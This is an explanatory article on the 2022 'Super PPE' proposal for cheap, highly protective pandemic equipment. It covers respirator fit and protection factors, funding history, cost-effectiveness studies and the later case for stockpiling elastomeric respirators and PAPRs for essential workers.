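# Super PPE: cheap, comfortable protective equipment against future pandemics

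## Respirators and their shortages before 2022

Super PPE is a 2022 proposal for personal protective equipment that would be good enough for an engineered pandemic and cheap, comfortable and plentiful enough for millions of workers. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, listed it among the projects it wanted to pay for. Studies in 2023 and 2024 favoured respirators already on sale, and by 2025 and 2026 the plans were mostly to stockpile them. Whether this was the right choice depends on what existing equipment can do and why the world ran short of it during COVID-19.

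### How a respirator protects

The filter in most disposable respirators is a mat of fine polypropylene fibres with an electrostatic charge. Large particles run into the fibres because they cannot follow the air as it bends round them. Very small particles move randomly and eventually hit a fibre. Particles of about 0.3 micrometres are harder to catch in either way, so regulators quote filter efficiency at roughly that size. An N95, the standard American disposable respirator, stops at least 95% of these particles, and a high-efficiency (HEPA) filter stops 99.97%.

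A good seal against the face is harder to achieve than a good filter. When the wearer breathes in, the pressure behind the facepiece falls below that of the room, and air enters along the path of least resistance. A gap beside the nose offers almost no resistance, so air carries particles in through it however good the filter is. *The protective performance of reusable cloth face masks, disposable procedure masks*, a comparison of masks on trained wearers, found that an effective face seal did far more to protect the wearer than the efficiency of the material. The KN95 masks in that comparison, made to the Chinese counterpart of the N95 standard, had material as good as an N95's but protected much less well. Yet the standards that classify masks test them under a tight fit and ignore gaps, as *The critical importance of mask seals on respirator performance* points out, although repeated use,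 careless wearing and changes of posture can all widen the gaps.

The protection factor puts both routes into one number: the concentration of particles outside the respirator divided by the concentration inside. Suppose that 0.5% of the particles in the room get through the filter and another 5% come in round the edge. The air inside then holds 5.5% of the outside concentration, and the factor is 1/0.055, or about 18. A perfect filter would raise it only to 20. Halving the leak and keeping the old filter would raise it to 33. (Strictly, leaking air bypasses the filter, so the two shares do not quite add up, but at these sizes the error is trivial.)

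A fit factor is the same ratio measured on one person in a short test. The wearer breathes normally, breathes deeply, turns and nods the head, reads aloud and bends over while an instrument counts particles inside and outside the facepiece. The overall result is the harmonic mean of the scores for each exercise, so one bad exercise lowers it sharply. Six exercises at 200 and one at 10 give a result of about 54. In cheaper tests, the wearer reports whether they can taste a bitter or sweet aerosol.

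Employers in the United States choose respirators by a different figure, the assigned protection factor. This is the protection that a class of respirator should give in a workplace with a continuing programme of training, fit testing and maintenance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, sets the values and lists them in *Assigned Protection Factors for the Revised Respiratory Protection Standard* (2009). The list includes powered air-purifying respirators (PAPRs), in which a battery-driven fan supplies filtered air.

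| Respirator | Assigned protection factor | Fit test required |
|---|---|---|
| N95 | 10 | Yes |
| Elastomeric half mask (reusable, covers nose and mouth) | 10 | Yes |
| Elastomeric full facepiece | 50 | Yes |
| PAPR with loose-fitting facepiece | 25 | No |
| PAPR with hood or helmet | 25, or 1,000 if the maker has test evidence | No |
| PAPR with tight half mask | 50 | Yes |
| PAPR with tight full facepiece | 1,000 | Yes |

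To pass a quantitative fit test in a half mask, a worker must reach a fit factor of 100, but the regulator assumes a protection factor of only 10 for that mask. Workers must repeat the test every year and whenever they switch models, and may not have facial hair under the seal.

### Why N95s and elastomeric half masks share a factor of 10

The figure of 10 reflects the low end of the protection measured in workplaces, not what a typical wearer gets. OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors* (2006), the rule that set the numbers, rests on 1,339 measurements from 16 studies of people at work in places such as battery plants and concrete-block works. The measurements had a geometric mean of 307 but varied widely, with a geometric standard deviation of 7.1, and OSHA used the 5th percentile, which 95% of measurements exceed. For a lognormal distribution with these values, the 5th percentile is about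 307 divided by 7.1 to the power 1.645, or 12. Calculated directly from the data, it was 18.1 for disposable respirators and 12.0 for elastomerics, both a little above 10.

If anything, the workplace data favor disposables, with only 1.6% of their measurements below 10, against 4.5% for elastomerics. Tests on volunteers often favor elastomerics. *Comparison of Performance of Three Different Types of Respiratory Protection Devices* (Lawrence, Duling and colleagues, 2006) reports tests of 15 models of each kind at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal body that approves respirators. Panels of 25 people put each model on six times. Without any fit testing, elastomerics averaged 36 and N95s 21, with 5th percentiles of 7 and 3. Among wearers who had passed a quantitative fit test, N95s did better, with a 5th percentile of 20.5 against 13.0 for elastomerics.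 The most likely explanation is that fit testing excludes poor matches between mask and face, which were more common with the N95s. Both kinds had N95-grade filters, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the better filters that many elastomerics accept.

The figures for wearers who had not been fit-tested are arguably the most relevant to a pandemic. OSHA accepted only studies whose researchers had trained and fit-tested the wearers, but millions of people given respirators in an emergency would have had neither training nor a fit test. According to the figures for wearers without fit tests, the least protected N95 wearers breathe in a third of the particles in the air around them.

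OSHA also heard two objections that matter more for infection than for dust. Several commenters suspected that large dust particles seldom leak past a face seal, so measurements in dusty trades would overstate a respirator's protection. OSHA replied that one study had found 10-micrometre particles inside the facepiece, and that particle size was unrelated to measured protection across studies. Nicas and Neuhaus, who had modelled workplace data statistically, argued that a protection factor should hold for 95% of workers on 95% of occasions, since a person's seal differs each time they put the mask on. Their method always gives a lower factor. OSHA rejected it because only seven studies, with 310 pairs of measurements, had suitable data. That was a fair objection, but harm from lead dust builds up over years, so days with a good seal offset days with a poor one, whereas a single morning with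 a poor seal might be enough to become infected with a lethal pathogen.

### Four kinds of equipment

An N95 is a mask-shaped filter that costs about $1.50 in normal times and needs no cleaning. Models without an exhalation valve also filter the wearer's exhaled air, which protects other people and is called source control. *Innovating Respirators* (Montazeri and Sandbrink, 2022), a review of the lessons of COVID-19, lists complaints of headaches, skin trouble, and a poorer fit on some faces, especially those of Asian women. A taste-based fit test takes at least 15 minutes per worker, and longer if the first model does not fit.

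An elastomeric respirator seals with a rubber or silicone facepiece and filters air through replaceable cartridges. The wearer can check the seal by blocking the filters and trying to breathe in. In work that Montazeri and Sandbrink cite, the masks survived more than 150 disinfections, though one procedure devised for crisis conditions took about 16 minutes per mask. Hospital staff feel safer in elastomerics than in N95s but find them less comfortable and harder to talk through. Like N95s, elastomerics require fit testing. Most models release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, so they don't protect other people if the wearer is infected, but a few have no such valve.

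In a powered air-purifying respirator (PAPR), a blower on the belt pulls room air through HEPA filters and pushes it up a hose into a hood at 170 litres a minute or more. This keeps the pressure inside the hood higher than outside, so air leaks out around the neck instead of being sucked in through gaps. A loose hood therefore needs no fit test and can be worn with a beard. *De Novo Powered Air-Purifying Respirator Design and Fabrication for Pandemic Response* (Kothakonda, Atta and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of health workers who fail N95 fit tests at about 10%, and for them a PAPR may be the only choice. Many wearers also find it the most comfortable option over long hours. Its drawbacks are the price, from about $800 to $2,000, the noise of the fan, and the need for charged batteries. The air leaving the hood is also unfiltered, so an infected wearer can infect others.

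The positive-pressure suit applies the same principle to the whole body. A hose or filtered blower inflates a sealed suit, so air leaks outwards through any tear. Staff in the highest-containment laboratories wear these suits and take a chemical shower on the way out. The suits were not designed for workers such as bus drivers or power-station crews. They have no face seal to test, but they are bulky and tiring to wear, and exhaled air normally leaves through unfiltered valves.

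### What COVID-19 showed about supply

Kothakonda and colleagues report that the price of N95s rose five- to tenfold during the pandemic. Hospitals reused single-use masks, risking a worse fit each time. The main bottleneck was the non-woven polypropylene fabric in the filters. Imported respirators were a poor substitute, since 60% of the KN95 models imported into the United States in 2020 and 2021 fell short of the N95 standard. Montazeri and Sandbrink also report an estimate that American essential workers outside health care would need at least 3.4 billion N95s for minimal protection during a 40-week biological catastrophe. These workers had no existing respirator programmes, and researchers had largely overlooked them.

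The pandemic provides less evidence about how well the equipment worked. Health workers caught COVID-19 more often than the general population despite their masks and training, but some caught it from colleagues during breaks or outside work. COVID-19 was clearly a mild test of the equipment. Montazeri and Sandbrink calculate that if it had killed 34% of known cases, as MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) does, deaths by the end of 2020 would have been 28.5 million instead of 1.97 million, though they concede that people would have behaved far more cautiously.

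Volunteers also designed respirators in response to the shortage. The Greater Boston Pandemic Fabrication Team (PanFab), a volunteer group around Harvard and MIT, developed a PAPR that others could build locally. Kothakonda and colleagues describe one version with a custom filter and a 3D-printed housing, whose parts cost $284, and another made with filters for a Milwaukee vacuum cleaner and a plastic pistol case, whose parts cost $328. The group estimated the price of a manufactured unit of the custom-filter version at $310, compared with $715 for an emergency PAPR that Ford and 3M had developed.

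The test results were encouraging but limited. Both filters stopped at least 99.99% of salt particles at 0.3 micrometres. Against an oil mist, the vacuum-cleaner filters stopped only 99.18% and 99.58%, short of the required 99.97%, though this shortfall matters more in a factory than on a hospital ward. The blower delivered about 240 litres a minute. The fit test, in which a bitter aerosol surrounds the hood, had only one subject. The user panel had four members, two clinicians who had not regularly used a PAPR before the pandemic and two technicians who had. They gave the custom version average scores of 4 to 5 out of 5 for comfort, sense of security and comparison with the equipment they already had. The panel was too small to establish that the custom version is better than a commercial PAPR, and the team did not claim otherwise.

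PanFab never obtained NIOSH approval for its design. Approval requires a manufacturer with a quality-control system as well as a working device, and commercial testing laboratories were overbooked. Initial prototypes took three months but the whole effort took eight, and the team blamed most of the delay on testing and on standards that prescribe procedures without explaining them. A British design, described in *A Personal Respirator to Improve Protection for Healthcare Workers Treating COVID-19 (PeRSo)*, used similarly cheap parts and passed the usual mask fit tests, and the doctors and nurses who tried it liked it. Small teams could therefore design a cheap PAPR in an emergency, but they could not turn one into an approved product in large numbers. NIOSH did open a new approval route during the pandemic for PAPRs suited to health care (Moore, Greenawald and colleagues, 2024, *Tips for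 Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*).

### Earlier calls for better respirators

Dissatisfaction with respirators long predated COVID-19. In 2008 the US Department of Veterans Affairs started Project BREATHE, a working group from nine federal departments and agencies, to recommend what a respirator for health workers should be like. Its 2009 report, *Better Respiratory Equipment Using Advanced Technologies for Healthcare Employees*, by Radonovich, Roberge and others, made 28 recommendations. The respirator should give a protection factor of 100 to most health workers, ideally 90% of them, in one size or as few as possible. It should still do so after 50 disinfections, each lasting a minute or less, and after ten years in air-conditioned storage. Health workers should be able to wear it for eight-hour shifts on ten consecutive days, with a 15-minute break every two hours,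 and to hear and speak as well as they could without it.

The group had already recommended most of what the 2022 proposal would ask for, except the protective suit. It did not specify a price and recommended only further studies of cost.

In 2012 NIOSH and the veterans' health service brought in two manufacturers to build respirators to these criteria. *A tolerability assessment of new respiratory protective devices* (Radonovich, Wizner and colleagues, 2019) compares four prototypes with two common N95s. Each of 335 health workers wore one device for about an hour of simulated nursing, then completed a questionnaire scored from 0 (best) to 47 (worst). The N95s scored 8.26 and 9.36. Three disposable prototypes scored between 5.71 and 6.09, clearly better than both N95s. The fourth, a reusable silicone hybrid, scored 7.70 and was clearly better than only the worse-scoring N95. The gains were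 just a few points after only an hour's wear, and the prototypes were not yet final designs. The project ended in 2016. Six years later Montazeri and Sandbrink found only marginal improvements on the market, such as an N95 for smaller faces and an elastomeric mask without an exhalation valve. They judged that no product yet combined high protection, comfort, durability and a low price.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded in a 2019 report that reusable elastomeric respirators were a workable way to meet a surge in demand, and that hospitals would manage the surge better if staff already used them day to day. They also called for better designs. Hospitals had made little use of elastomerics when COVID-19 arrived the following winter, and in 2024 Moore and colleagues at NIOSH were still urging employers to start using them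 routinely before the next shortage.

In 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research centre on epidemics and biological threats, argued in its report *Masks and Respirators for the 21st Century* that the United States needed better masks and respirators than those it had used during the pandemic. It said that getting them would require changes in federal policy. The Future Fund pursued much the same goal a year later with private money.

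## The 2022 proposal for Super PPE

The name "Super PPE" comes from *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, a list of six kinds of project that Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley posted online in January 2022. Alley was co-chief executive of Alvea, a vaccine start-up. Snyder-Beattie was a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with more than $1 billion available for preventing pandemics, so readers could take the list as a hint of what a large funder might pay for. *Let's get serious about preventing the next pandemic* (2022), a post from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, called the idea "Actually good PPE".

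### The January list

Snyder-Beattie and Alley argued that ordinary masks and suits take training to fit properly, can seldom be reused, and work better against routine hazards than extreme ones. Military gear and the suits used in the highest-containment laboratories protect against extreme hazards, but they are bulky, restrictive and far too scarce for millions of workers. The pair thought it plausible that good materials science and product design could produce equipment that was highly effective in the worst cases and also easy to use, reliable for long periods, cheap and abundant.

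According to *List of lists of concrete biosecurity project ideas*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy panel, had already asked for much of this in September 2021, including reusable and self-disinfecting equipment, modular designs, and rapid production from widely available materials. Snyder-Beattie and Alley added the commercial goal of a suit that would let people with severely weakened immune systems lead relatively normal lives, at a price low enough to persuade the US government to buy 100 million units for the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. They also wanted the suit to meet military specifications, such as protecting its wearer from a direct hit of anthrax.

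One hundred million units would cover about three in ten Americans. The proposal gives no price, but whether the goal makes sense depends on it. Later that year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a figure of about $2,000 for a high-containment suit, which would put the order at $200 billion. Even at $100 each, the suits would cost $10 billion. Starting with customers who wear a suit every day presumably helps, since they would insist on comfort and would keep a factory in business between pandemics.

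One argument for protective equipment over drugs and vaccines was that a government can store it before anyone knows what the threat is. A suit that keeps out one airborne pathogen should also keep out the next, unlike a smallpox vaccine, which does nothing against a new virus. But the seals, filters and batteries of a cheap suit would all have to last for years in storage.

The other argument is that a physical barrier is "defensively stable", meaning that an attacker cannot easily get round it by engineering the pathogen. Someone able to alter a microbe may be able to make it resist an antibiotic or escape a vaccine, but a filter catches a particle by its size and motion, whatever genome it carries. This seems right about the filter material, but an attacker could still take advantage of leaks. A pathogen that infects at a lower dose, or that patients shed in greater numbers, makes the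 same small leak more dangerous. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 lets in a tenth of the particles, which might be enough to infect the wearer. The argument is therefore much stronger for equipment with very high protection factors than for protective equipment in general, which helps explain why the proposal was for a suit.

Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that most of the projects on their list could cut catastrophic biological risk by more than 1% or so in relative terms, but they did not show how they derived this figure. If the risk over the next century were 1%, a 1% relative cut would lower it by 0.01 percentage points. They were more confident in the general direction than in the particulars, and they warned that they had not investigated the details of each idea thoroughly. They also suspected that the scarcest input would be executive talent, rather than money or biological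 expertise.

### The Future Fund's entry and its grants

At the end of February 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced its launch, with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. It published a list of projects it wanted to fund, with 38 at launch according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. It was especially interested in projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

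*List of lists of concrete biosecurity project ideas* notes that several of the fund's biosecurity ideas came directly from the January list, though the fund rewrote them. For example, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reprinted its entry on an early detection centre for new pathogens in a call for further ideas. The entry kept Snyder-Beattie and Alley's reasoning and some of their phrasing, but the fund dropped their estimate of $50 million a year and their suggested 100 samples a day, and added wastewater as a source of samples. The fund probably adapted the entry on protective equipment in a similar way. In any case, the 100 million units and the anthrax test were Snyder-Beattie and Alley's goals, and the fund's announcement did not commit it to either.

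By June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) had already made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 30, worth about $30 million, were for biological risk and recovery from catastrophe. Only one example in its June update mentions protective equipment. It is a $1.2 million grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to hire several key staff to work on universal screening of DNA orders, a reliable early-warning system and protective equipment. The update does not give separate amounts for the three. The equipment work was to coordinate development and delivery to essential workers, so a grant like this could not have produced a suit.

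The Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab, led by SecureBio co-founder Kevin Esvelt, was working on similar projects that autumn. According to Rethink Priorities, the group was identifying essential workers, pressing for more protective equipment in national stockpiles, and looking for other ways to sterilise next-generation equipment.

The FTX Future Fund had also hoped its open call would attract technology founders from outside the field. A company making tens of millions of suits would have needed such a founder. The call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund financed 69 of them. But most of the applications that interested it came from people already in the field or in the effective altruism movement, the loose community of donors and researchers to which the fund belonged. Few outside founders came forward to start new projects, and the fund rated the call "worse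 than expected" at launching massively scalable ones.

By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, Fortune (2022) reported. FTX entered bankruptcy on 11 November. Recipients could no longer count on money the fund had promised and might have to return money already paid, as Ohio State News' *Crypto exchange bankruptcy is bad news for some charities* explained. Within nine months, Super PPE had lost the only funder that had publicly offered to spend on the scale proposed. Open Philanthropy, Snyder-Beattie's employer, still had money and planned to investigate the subject further.

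### A plan for a better suit

Andy Graham and Tom Milton, two engineers who ran a consultancy, took up the idea in September 2022. They wanted to begin with a feasibility study, in which they would interview users, examine existing products in detail, and work out what equipment would have to do in a catastrophe and how it would reach people. If the results were good, they would build prototypes and reach a final product in two to five years. They planned to start with a better PAPR and might then extend it to a full suit. Grants would pay for the early stages and, ideally, venture capital would pay for the later ones.

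The order of work was sensible, though Graham and Milton were confident of the answer before doing the study. They had "extremely high confidence" that civilisation would need something like the suits used in high-containment laboratories to recover from a biological catastrophe that had escaped containment. They conceded that they had no source for this and that the literature tended to take it for granted. The claim matters a great deal because a cheaper respirator might keep enough people at work in all but the most extreme cases, which would make the suit a very expensive addition.

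### The Rethink Priorities study

Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities spent about 15 hours on Super PPE in the autumn of 2022, to help her team decide whether to found an organisation to develop it. Her study appeared in February 2023. She described herself as a junior generalist with no background in biosecurity, and she relied heavily on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's judgement.

Buhl's most useful step was to separate two products that the January list had combined. Type I equipment protects its wearer well and is cheap, easy to use and made from common materials, so factories can quickly make more of it. A better PAPR or a simpler positive-pressure suit would count. Type II equipment protects as well as possible, lasts a long time and needs no electricity, so people could still use it if the power grid failed. Its price and convenience matter less. She thought one product might eventually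 meet both sets of requirements, but she expected trade-offs in the short run. If she was right, the January list was too demanding for a first project. She concentrated on Type I, partly because it seemed more tractable and partly because she noticed the case for Type II only late in her research.

She thought that Type I equipment would help mainly by keeping society running. Governments might store enough for about 10% of their populations for six months. Medical staff, power workers, delivery drivers and others who cannot work from home would wear it, so essential services would continue and panic would be less likely to add famine and war to the pandemic. For the United States, this means equipment for about 33 million people, a third of the 100 million units in the January list.

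To estimate the cost of developing a suit, Buhl extended Graham and Milton's estimate of two to five years to between three and ten, since projects usually overrun. Ten senior researchers at $150,000 a year would cost $4.5 million to $15 million over that time. A hundred prototypes at $2,000 each would add only $200,000, which she thought far too little. The total also looked low compared with similar research projects, so she raised it, "somewhat arbitrarily", to between $10 million and $50 million, with $30 million as her central figure. A rough check is a 2021 contract in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agreed to pay $19.3 million for the development of lighter protective equipment for soldiers.

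She then estimated how much the spending would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. She multiplied the existential risk from pandemics by the share that the equipment would remove, and compared the result with the cost. Her model's median estimate was $27 million for each 0.01 percentage point of risk removed, with a 70% interval from $1.8 million to $260 million. This was very good value by her team's standards.

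Buhl rightly gave the model little weight. Her estimate that the suit would remove 0.5% to 5% of the risk was her reading of Snyder-Beattie and Alley's "more than 1% or so", so the model adds almost nothing to their opinion. She was also not sure that they meant existential risk. For the risk itself, she used the range of published estimates for this century, from 0.0002% to 3%, which is a factor of 15,000. If the suit costs $30 million and removes 1% of the risk, each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed costs $10 million under the highest estimate and $150 billion under the lowest. The top of the published interval is far below $150 billion.

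The model probably also had a technical fault. Its result changed each time Buhl reran it, sometimes tenfold, and was occasionally negative. A negative price makes little sense here, so the model was presumably sampling negative values for some inputs. Buhl said she had little practice with the software and might have made basic errors.

The model also left out the costs of manufacturing the suits, storing them and persuading governments to buy them. Buhl assumed, for simplicity, that the equipment would "catch on". At $2,000 per suit, supplying 33 million Americans would cost about $66 billion, more than 2,000 times her estimate for development. A successful design would have to be much cheaper, but buying the suits would almost certainly still cost more than developing them.

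She was cautiously in favour of the idea overall, and thought it about 60% likely that better protective equipment belonged among the top 20 ideas on her team's list, leaving aside whether the team was suited to it. A group could build prototypes and learn a good deal within a year, which is unusual for work on existential risk. But people with more expertise were already working on it, so she advised against founding a new organisation.

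### Could better equipment do harm?

Snyder-Beattie and Alley warned that a hostile country might see an order for 100 million suits as preparation for biological war and respond with a weapons programme of its own. They advised the manufacturer to describe the product carefully and to sell it freely worldwide, as a sign of defensive intent.

Buhl's own list of dangers starts with a related one, that attackers could use the equipment to protect their own side. In an especially bad case, they would steal a government's stockpile and leave its population defenceless. She replied that any overall increase in risk should be small, because attackers can already vaccinate their own people, though equipment might be cheaper and easier, and because the equipment also helps defenders. This reply works only if the defenders have the equipment too. One reason for a state not to release a contagious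 pathogen is that it may spread back across the border, and a country with suits for its essential workers would have less to fear from that than a neighbour with none. The advice to sell everywhere is therefore a better answer than Buhl's, if poorer countries can afford the equipment.

She judged an arms race unlikely, because many other things are more likely to provoke one than protective equipment, which might even deter attacks by making them less effective. The other risks seem small. Research on how pathogens spread could help someone who designs them, but developing a suit is mostly ordinary engineering. Publicity about the flaws of current equipment could give attackers ideas, though they have probably looked into it already. Governments that stockpile the new equipment might neglect other precautions, but the project might equally draw their attention to the problem.

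### The demand objection

A more serious objection came from Aman Patel, who led the group Technologies for Pandemic Defense and whom Buhl consulted. He was 80% to 90% confident that the biggest barrier was low demand for highly protective equipment. If buyers wanted it, he argued, ordinary companies could and would develop it. He was also about 70% confident that effective altruists should work on securing demand, making stockpiles effective, and measuring how well equipment protects against the worst pathogens, rather than on the technology itself. His own group was trying to set up an advance market commitment, in which buyers promise to buy a product that has yet to be developed.

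If Patel was right, a $30 million design project would produce a good suit that nobody ordered. Buhl found his view plausible and called it her greatest uncertainty. She could not use her cost-effectiveness model to settle the question, because she had built it on the assumption that the equipment would have buyers.

Project BREATHE, the earlier federal respirator project, gives Patel some support, since health workers liked several of its prototypes but the market barely changed. It is a weak test, though, because a hospital could reasonably decline to pay extra for so small a gain in comfort. A suit that was far better and far cheaper than anything on sale might create its own demand. Snyder-Beattie and Alley were in effect counting on this, since they expected the government to buy because the price was low.

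A commenter on Buhl's study who had worked on an early PAPR prototype with another engineer, Cass Springer, was less hopeful. The commenter wrote that progress had been much harder than expected, called "the demand/scale thing" "a real killer," and doubted that "scrappy young engineers" were the solution.

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities published a list of 20 projects that might reduce existential risk, and tentatively ranked finding markets for biodefence technologies among the five most promising. Often nobody had identified who would buy these technologies in normal times. The list's example of possible buyers was people with suppressed immune systems, for whom Snyder-Beattie and Alley had wanted to design their suit.

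## 2023 and 2024: the case for respirators already on sale

At the end of 2022, Montazeri and Sandbrink still held that the ideal respirator for a stockpile did not exist. Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT had also first thought that the world needed better masks, and probably breakthroughs in materials science to make them. Esvelt, Ben Mueller and Vaishnav Sunil wrote in *Essential Workers Need Essential Protection*, a 2024 essay in The Latecomer, that their research had "largely disproved this notion", because manufacturers already sold PAPRs that gave near-absolute protection. *Towards a Theory of Pandemic-Proof PPE* (2024), a larger study by the biosecurity non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific (since bought by Deloitte), also favoured existing products, but mostly elastomeric respirators. By 2024 the main disagreement was over which existing respirator governments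 should buy.

### The Gryphon and Blueprint study

Blueprint and Gryphon set out to find what vital workers would need against a "feasible, worst-case pathogen". They chose a virus as infectious and hardy as measles, as fast-spreading as the COVID-19 virus, and as harmful to vital workers as the 1918 influenza, according to Founders Pledge's *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy*.

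The scenario is more extreme in transmission than in lethality. Measles has about five times the reproduction number of COVID-19, but the 1918 influenza probably killed only 2% or 3% of those it infected. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, 2025) warn against treating the scenario as the worst case, since H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. If the virus were deadlier, workers might demand far better protection before agreeing to come to work.

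How good a respirator must be depends on how much virus its wearer would otherwise inhale, which increases with time spent in shared air. In a simple infection model, someone who inhales *d* doses has a 1 − e^(−d) chance of infection, where one dose is the amount that infects 63% of people. Suppose that a person without a respirator would inhale five doses during an eight-hour shift in a shared room. A respirator with a protection factor of 10 cuts this to half a dose, which still infects 39% of wearers. On a half-hour visit to the same room, the same respirator keeps the risk to 3%. A protection factor of 100 lowers the risk for the full shift to 5%, but over ten such shifts the total risk reaches 39%.

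Those doses are invented, but the study's conclusion follows the same pattern. Mulhall and colleagues summarise it as saying that N95s may protect people who work outdoors or alone, but that everyone else needs something better. Walker, Straus and colleagues (2024), in *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection*, report similar modelling presented by an unnamed speaker at a meeting. The speaker thought an N95 was sufficient in most scenarios if the wearer got and kept a good fit, but not when workers share a space for long periods. Elastomerics did better because less air leaked round the edge, while the difference in filters hardly mattered.

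The case for elastomerics therefore depends heavily on fit. In the 2006 NIOSH tests, the worst-fitting 5% of elastomerics gave protection factors below 7 to people who hadn't had a fit test. In the example above, a factor of 7 means a 51% risk per shift, so the argument against N95s in shared rooms also applies to badly fitting elastomerics. People at the meeting thought it was easier to get a good fit with an elastomeric than with an N95, but they expected problems outside health care, where few workers have an occupational health team to help them.

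Blueprint and Gryphon recommended that governments store enough respirators to protect vital workers for 150 days. They estimated that the United States would need 58 million elastomeric units, including an allowance for loss and damage. They recommended that elastomerics make up 90% of the stockpile and PAPRs the other 10%, for workers who cannot wear an elastomeric.

They counted as vital all workers in agriculture and health care, about 39% of those in industry, 38% in services and 40% in the military. Mulhall and colleagues applied these shares to American employment and got about 45 million people, so the 58 million units allow about 1.3 per worker. They also estimated a bare minimum of 14 million workers, assuming that restaurants and shops close, food is delivered to homes, and only a fifth of health workers keep working. With the same allowance for spares, this smaller group would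 need 18 million respirators.

The definition hardly affects the budget for elastomerics. They cost $20 to $40 each, according to *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo. All 58 million would cost $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion, a small fraction of the $66 billion or so needed to buy $2,000 suits for a tenth of the population. But if one-tenth of such a stockpile were PAPRs, those 6 million or so would take most of the money, costing $6 billion to $11 billion at the $1,000 to $1,800 each that Esvelt, Mueller and Sunil quote. They would also take up about three years of the world's output, since manufacturers sell about 2 million PAPRs a year.

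### Costs and preferences

Walker and colleagues cite the study's estimates that supplying one person for a year of a pandemic would cost $62.50 to $392.50 with N95s and $30 to $180 with an elastomeric respirator. The elastomeric costs about half as much at either end of the range, though the ranges overlap. The N95 figures match one mask per working day for 250 days at 25 cents to $1.57 each, which suggests normal prices. At 2020 prices, which were five to ten times higher, the gap would be much wider.

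Cleaning could easily use up the saving. If a worker on $20 an hour spends five minutes cleaning the mask after each of 250 shifts, the time costs over $400 a year, more than the whole estimate for N95s. A hospital that disinfects masks in batches could presumably clean them for much less, and in a severe shortage the labour would be worth paying for anyway.

Elastomerics have a clearer advantage in storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that they take up 1.5% of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s. The facepieces often last ten years, but the filters typically last five, no longer than an N95, so the stockpile's owner must replace them halfway through.

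Evidence on which respirators people prefer comes mainly from hospitals. In 2016, researchers surveyed 1,152 health workers in medical systems that had adopted reusable respirators. They preferred elastomerics to N95s for dangerous situations, such as caring for a patient with active tuberculosis. In a larger survey in 2021, about half of health workers preferred an elastomeric or a PAPR to an N95. The most common complaint about elastomerics was difficulty communicating.

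Walker and colleagues go too far in concluding from the 2016 result that user acceptance is no barrier in health care. Respondents whose employers already supplied the masks are not typical, and in 2021 roughly half did not prefer the reusable kinds. The result is still encouraging for a stockpile, because the workers wanted elastomerics in dangerous situations, and a severe pandemic is one.

In a 2015 survey of 289 decision-makers at health facilities, which Mulhall and colleagues use, 67% reported a stockpile of N95s, 24% one of PAPRs and 6% one of elastomerics, though half did not know whether they had a stockpile of elastomerics or did not answer. Haas reported in *Reusable Respirators for Healthcare Use* that American health systems were beginning to adopt elastomerics by 2021. People at the Johns Hopkins meeting said that hospitals with several kinds of respirator had coped longer in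 early 2020 before needing extra supplies, though those hospitals may have been better prepared in general.

In hospitals that adopted reusable respirators, cleaning was inadequate when left to individual staff, and inconvenient storage kept some staff from getting a respirator when they needed one. Some people at the meeting favoured a shared pool, in which staff hand in a used mask after each shift and later collect a clean one, possibly from a vending machine. Firefighters already share equipment this way. But hospitals had little reason to make the effort, since many regard the N95 as the gold standard.

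### PAPR or elastomeric respirator

Esvelt, Mueller and Sunil's first argument for PAPRs is that a loose hood needs no fit test. They argued that nobody could organise fit tests for all essential workers in the middle of a pandemic. At 15 minutes each, one round for 45 million people would take 11 million hours. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* requires pandemic-proof equipment to work without a fit test. Elastomeric respirators do not meet that requirement, though Blueprint and Gryphon count them as pandemic-proof.

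Workers' confidence also matters. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* warns that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. A power-station operator who doubts the seal of a half mask may well stay at home. Some British specialists also prefer PAPRs and, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Formation of a pandemic RPE expert group*, want to move health care away from FFP3 masks, the high-grade European disposables.

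*Use of powered air-purifying respirator (PAPR) by healthcare workers*, a systematic review, found no difference in infection rates between staff who wore PAPRs against COVID-19 and staff who wore other suitable respirators. The devices may still differ in how well they protect, since staff could also catch the virus away from patients. However, the claim that PAPRs give near-absolute protection is based on how they work and on laboratory measurements, rather than on evidence of fewer infections.

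The main argument against PAPRs is their price, which is 25 to 90 times that of an elastomeric. Esvelt, Mueller and Sunil expected large orders to bring the price down, and mentioned a start-up that claimed to have built a PAPR for health workers for $300 but lacked the demand to bring it to market. Even at $300, a PAPR would cost 7 to 15 times as much as an elastomeric, so a government with a fixed budget would have to leave most of its vital workers without a PAPR.

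Beards are a strong reason to use PAPRs, and religious dress or assistive devices also prevent some workers from wearing an elastomeric respirator. Any stockpile therefore needs some PAPRs, and the study's tenth is meant for these workers. Whether a tenth is enough depends on how many others would fail a fit test.

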